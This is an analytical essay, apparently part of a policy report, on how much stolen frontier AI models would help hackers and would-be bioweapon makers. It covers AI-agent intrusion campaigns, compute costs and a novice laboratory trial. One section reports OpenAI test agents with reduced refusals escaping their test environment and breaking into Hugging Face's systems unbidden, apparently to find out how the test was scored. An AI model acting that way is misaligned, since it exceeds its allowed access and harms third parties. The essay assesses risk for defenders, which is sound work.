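newmoney's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στα υπουργεία Εξωτερικών και Δικαιοσύνης* describes what is probably the same intrusion, into the Greek foreign and justice ministries. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority called it "low-level" and said that a Chinese group known in the field was probably behind it, though he warned that such attacks are hard to pin on a particular state. His authority said it had dealt with the attempts effectively, while press reports said the intruders had read official email.

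### What a billion tokens cost

Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. That many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with an Opus model, at the rates AISI estimated for its simulated network attack. Vapor Panda may have paid less, since Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that it might have run models on its own hardware.

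A larger model would have cost far more. Sixteen B200 chips running Kimi K3 at the speed Lambda measured would take about 11 days to process 1.4 billion tokens, and renting them would cost about $25,000 at $6 per chip-hour. A good cache would reduce the time and cost considerably, because agents repeatedly read much of the same text, but an attacker with 200 targets would still notice the extra cost.

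Hackers appear to have made the same calculation. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that researchers had not yet recorded an incident involving K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run. K3 was stronger than DeepSeek's models, and anyone could download it. The hackers chose DeepSeek because it was cheap and fairly capable, and had weak safeguards against hacking requests.

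This suggests that not all hackers are waiting for a better model. For attacks on hundreds of targets at once, many seem to prefer a cheap model that is good enough. A thief who had stolen a frontier model might well still use DeepSeek for most of the work and save the stolen model for the few targets they couldn't breach with DeepSeek.

### What the attackers knew already

People disagree about how skilled Vapor Panda was. Meyers told Korean reporters that the group was already sophisticated and that AI let it attack hundreds of organisations at once. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group, quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", slang for people who use other people's hacking tools without understanding them. If Meyers is right, the model multiplied skill the group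 already had, but if Nambiar is right, it supplied some of the skill, which would be more worrying. The old Greek files are slight evidence for Meyers's view, since a beginner is less likely to have had them, although leaked files circulate.

A smaller case allows a more direct comparison, because the same person attacked some targets with an AI agent and others by hand. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the records of a lone operator in southern China who worked on breaking into software. In May 2026 he started an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. It chose a flaw, found 84 systems that might have it, and failed to break into any of them. It then moved to a more promising product, looked at about 100 of the roughly 25,000 Chinese systems that used it, and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed to break into those too, because the attack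 needed a public page and the pages it found required a login.

His manual attacks worked better. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems belonging to others. The agent also gave him away by making his whole working folder, including its own logs, visible on the internet.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close and would have broken into targets with weaker settings. That may be true, but one could say the same of many failed attacks. The comparison with the operator's manual attacks is also loose, because those used different flaws against different targets. It does suggest that in May a skilled person could still do better alone than by leaving the work to a cheap model.

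Agents seem to do better once a person has already gained access. Kaspersky, another security company, described an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the attackers broke in by hand and explored for about a day. They returned two weeks later with an AI agent, which took control of the main administrator accounts within three to four days.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the technology company Cisco's research team Talos, gives broader evidence on skill, drawn from records of attackers' conversations with AI coding tools that were left behind on the computers they used. Skilled people built very effective attack tools with AI, while beginners built things that technically worked but were limited and hard to improve. One man with little grasp of programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic, and he seemed to control nearly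 2,000 hijacked televisions he could use to do it. He then spent much of his time asking the model to fix the software and arguing with it when it refused.

With a stolen model that didn't refuse requests, he would not have had to argue, and he might have had fewer mistakes to fix. But Talos could study only attackers who had carelessly left their records exposed, so its sample probably contains too many beginners and too few of the people a well-run intelligence service would employ.

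The best evidence that AI can make up for a lack of staff comes from South Korea, where an unknown attacker used ARTEX to steal data from financial organisations, according to CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* page. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI said in an alert on 13 November that the attacks had exposed personal information on about 67,000 people, and that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. It is unclear how much the Korean attacker already knew about hacking, so the case is good evidence of what one person can do but weaker evidence of what a beginner can do.

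### More attacks of a familiar kind

So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do more of what they already did. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that state and criminal groups had adopted ARTEX by November and that it introduced no new techniques. One group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, but it also made 151,000 failed sign-in attempts in a single run, which a watchful company would notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be built to avoid detection.

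The number of attacks appears to have risen sharply. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. Both companies sell security services, and both may be getting better at recognising such attacks, so the true growth could be smaller.

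Some attackers don't pay for the computing either. Amazon found a campaign in which agents searched for keys to other people's AI accounts, and the attackers used the stolen keys to keep the agents running. Like the Fireworks AI intruders, these attackers didn't need stolen weights.

Many of the attackers did not run the model weights themselves. The lone operator in China used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could in principle have cut him off, just as OpenAI disabled an account it believed was his. A thief with a private copy would be harder to stop than most of the people in these cases. The thief might also have a much more capable model than they did, and these attacks cannot show what difference that would make.

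### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face is better evidence on that point. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They were frontier models running with reduced refusals, which is close to what a successful thief would have. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the case, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

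Cisco Talos says the agents found and combined real vulnerabilities and compromised systems that Hugging Face was using to run its business. After July, it is much harder to doubt that success on AISI's simulated test networks carries over to real companies, at least for the best models, even though those networks have no defenders.

Cisco Talos goes too far in concluding that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent", because the agents also had OpenAI's chips and software to run on for as long as the test lasted. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

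Running 1,200 agents at once elsewhere would take roughly 38 copies of Kimi K3 on about 600 B200 chips, based on the rate Lambda measured for that model. Renting the chips for three days at $6 per chip-hour would cost about $260,000. Almost no individual could afford that, but it is about a quarter of the $1 million that RAND gives as the upper budget for an OC3 operation, such as one run by a crime syndicate.

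The calculation could be too low, because OpenAI's models may be larger than K3, or too high, because the agents may not all have been active at once. It is also unclear whether the attack needed hundreds of agents or only a dozen. For a dozen, one copy of the model would be enough, and most criminal groups could afford to run it.

The case also shows how slowly an attack by agents can come to light, even when the developer can monitor them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents on its own machines, did not conclude until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If a thief ran a stolen copy of a model, no developer would have records of its activity.

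### What novices managed in a laboratory

For biology, the best experiment is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet.

Very few people in either group completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

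Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

The uncertainty grows when a project needs several tasks in a row. Suppose it needs three, and success at each is independent of the others. A 1.4-fold gain on each task would make success at all three about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). At the lower end of the interval, success would be about 0.4 times as likely (0.74³), and at the upper end it would be 18 times as likely (2.62³). Real tasks aren't independent, and someone who is already likely to succeed can't become 18 times as likely to succeed. But the calculation shows that a trial of this size is compatible with very different conclusions about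 a whole project.

The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence that the models made no difference. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The trial is also getting old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable one with the models of 2026, which are much better at most tasks that can be tested on a computer. Newer models might coach a beginner through a failed experiment much more effectively. They might also be held back by the same obstacle, since someone still has to notice what went wrong at the bench and describe it correctly.

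### Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5

Anthropic assessed a newer model, Mythos 5, in its June 2026 system card, a document that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons.

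This is compatible with the trial, because a group with trained biologists and a laboratory can use advice that a novice could not follow. The biology users Anthropic disclosed in September were also working scientists.

Anthropic's statement is the judgement of the company that built the model, and no outsider has confirmed it by watching a well-resourced group at work. Developers have commercial reasons to say both that their models are impressive and that they are safe to sell. But this statement is an awkward admission for a company to make about its own product, and it describes almost exactly what a thief would have. If it is right, stealing Mythos 5 would have given a well-resourced group real help.

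Other developers expect the danger in biology to grow. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and "soon the bio ability", would reach a point where the models could do harm. Their hacking ability seems to have reached that point already.

### Why the two domains differ

A language model can break into a network by itself because every step takes place in software, but growing a virus requires a person to obtain the materials, work with them safely and recognise when a culture has failed.

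| | Breaking into a network | Making a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Mostly the model, through a harness | Mostly people, with advice from the model |
| Materials | Chips, an internet connection and free tools | Organisms, equipment and supplies, some of them controlled |
| Time for one attempt | Seconds to days | Days to months |
| Feedback | An error message or a successful login | An experiment that may fail for no obvious reason |
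| Adding workers | Run more copies | Recruit and train people |
| After the first success | Use or sell the data, or demand a ransom | Make enough, keep it stable and release it without being caught |

The difference in the number of attempts is especially important. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hacker with a 4.5% chance of success per target, about Vapor Panda's confirmed rate, has a more than 99.9% chance of getting into at least one of 200 targets. A group making a weapon might have a similar chance of success per attempt, say 5%, but only enough time and material for three attempts. It would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

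If a stolen model doubles p in both cases, the hacker who would accept any victim becomes only slightly more likely to find one, because that was almost certain already, though there would be more victims. The laboratory group's chance of success rises from 14% to 27%. A better model could therefore matter a great deal in biology if it raises the chance of success in the laboratory, which the trial did not settle.

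A hacker who needs to get into a particular well-defended network is in a similar position to the laboratory group. Large numbers don't help, and a noisy failure may alert the defenders and spoil the next attempt, so the quality of the model matters much more for this kind of attack.

Getting into a network also does not necessarily cause serious harm. The attacks described above mostly led to stolen data and access to private systems, with no reported deaths or physical damage. A criminal still has to turn access into money, and a spy needs somebody to use what the agents collect.

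### What holds each thief back

In hacking, a lone beginner is limited mainly by the model's capability. Existing free models can help a beginner to some extent, but they still make mistakes that someone has to recognise and correct. A stolen frontier model might catch and correct more of its own mistakes, if the beginner could get it working and pay for enough output. The lone operator Unit 42 studied had skill of his own, but a better model might have helped him too, by succeeding where his agent failed.

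Most criminal groups have less need of a stolen frontier model. They can already attack weakly protected organisations with DeepSeek, and their profits depend more on finding victims who will pay and on avoiding arrest than on how capable their model is. DeepSeek's limits matter when these groups target organisations that keep their software up to date, because breaking in often requires a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

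An intelligence service already has people who can find such flaws, but their time is limited, and a free model can do the routine work for them. A stolen frontier model would help more with the hardest targets, and a large state would have enough chips to run hundreds of copies against them at once.

In biology, lab work is the main obstacle for a novice. On present evidence, a novice who stole a better model would still lack the materials, the practical skill and a safe place to work. That evidence comes from older models, so this conclusion is less certain than the one about hacking.

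A stolen model is most likely to be the missing piece for a group that already has trained biologists and a working laboratory. Such a group can carry out the steps the model suggests, report the results and ask again. Few terrorist groups have had both, but one that did could gain from a stolen model what Anthropic says Mythos 5 offers.

A state with a weapons programme has specialists and laboratories. A model might save it time, but fear of retaliation and of infecting its own population probably restrains it more than a lack of advice does.
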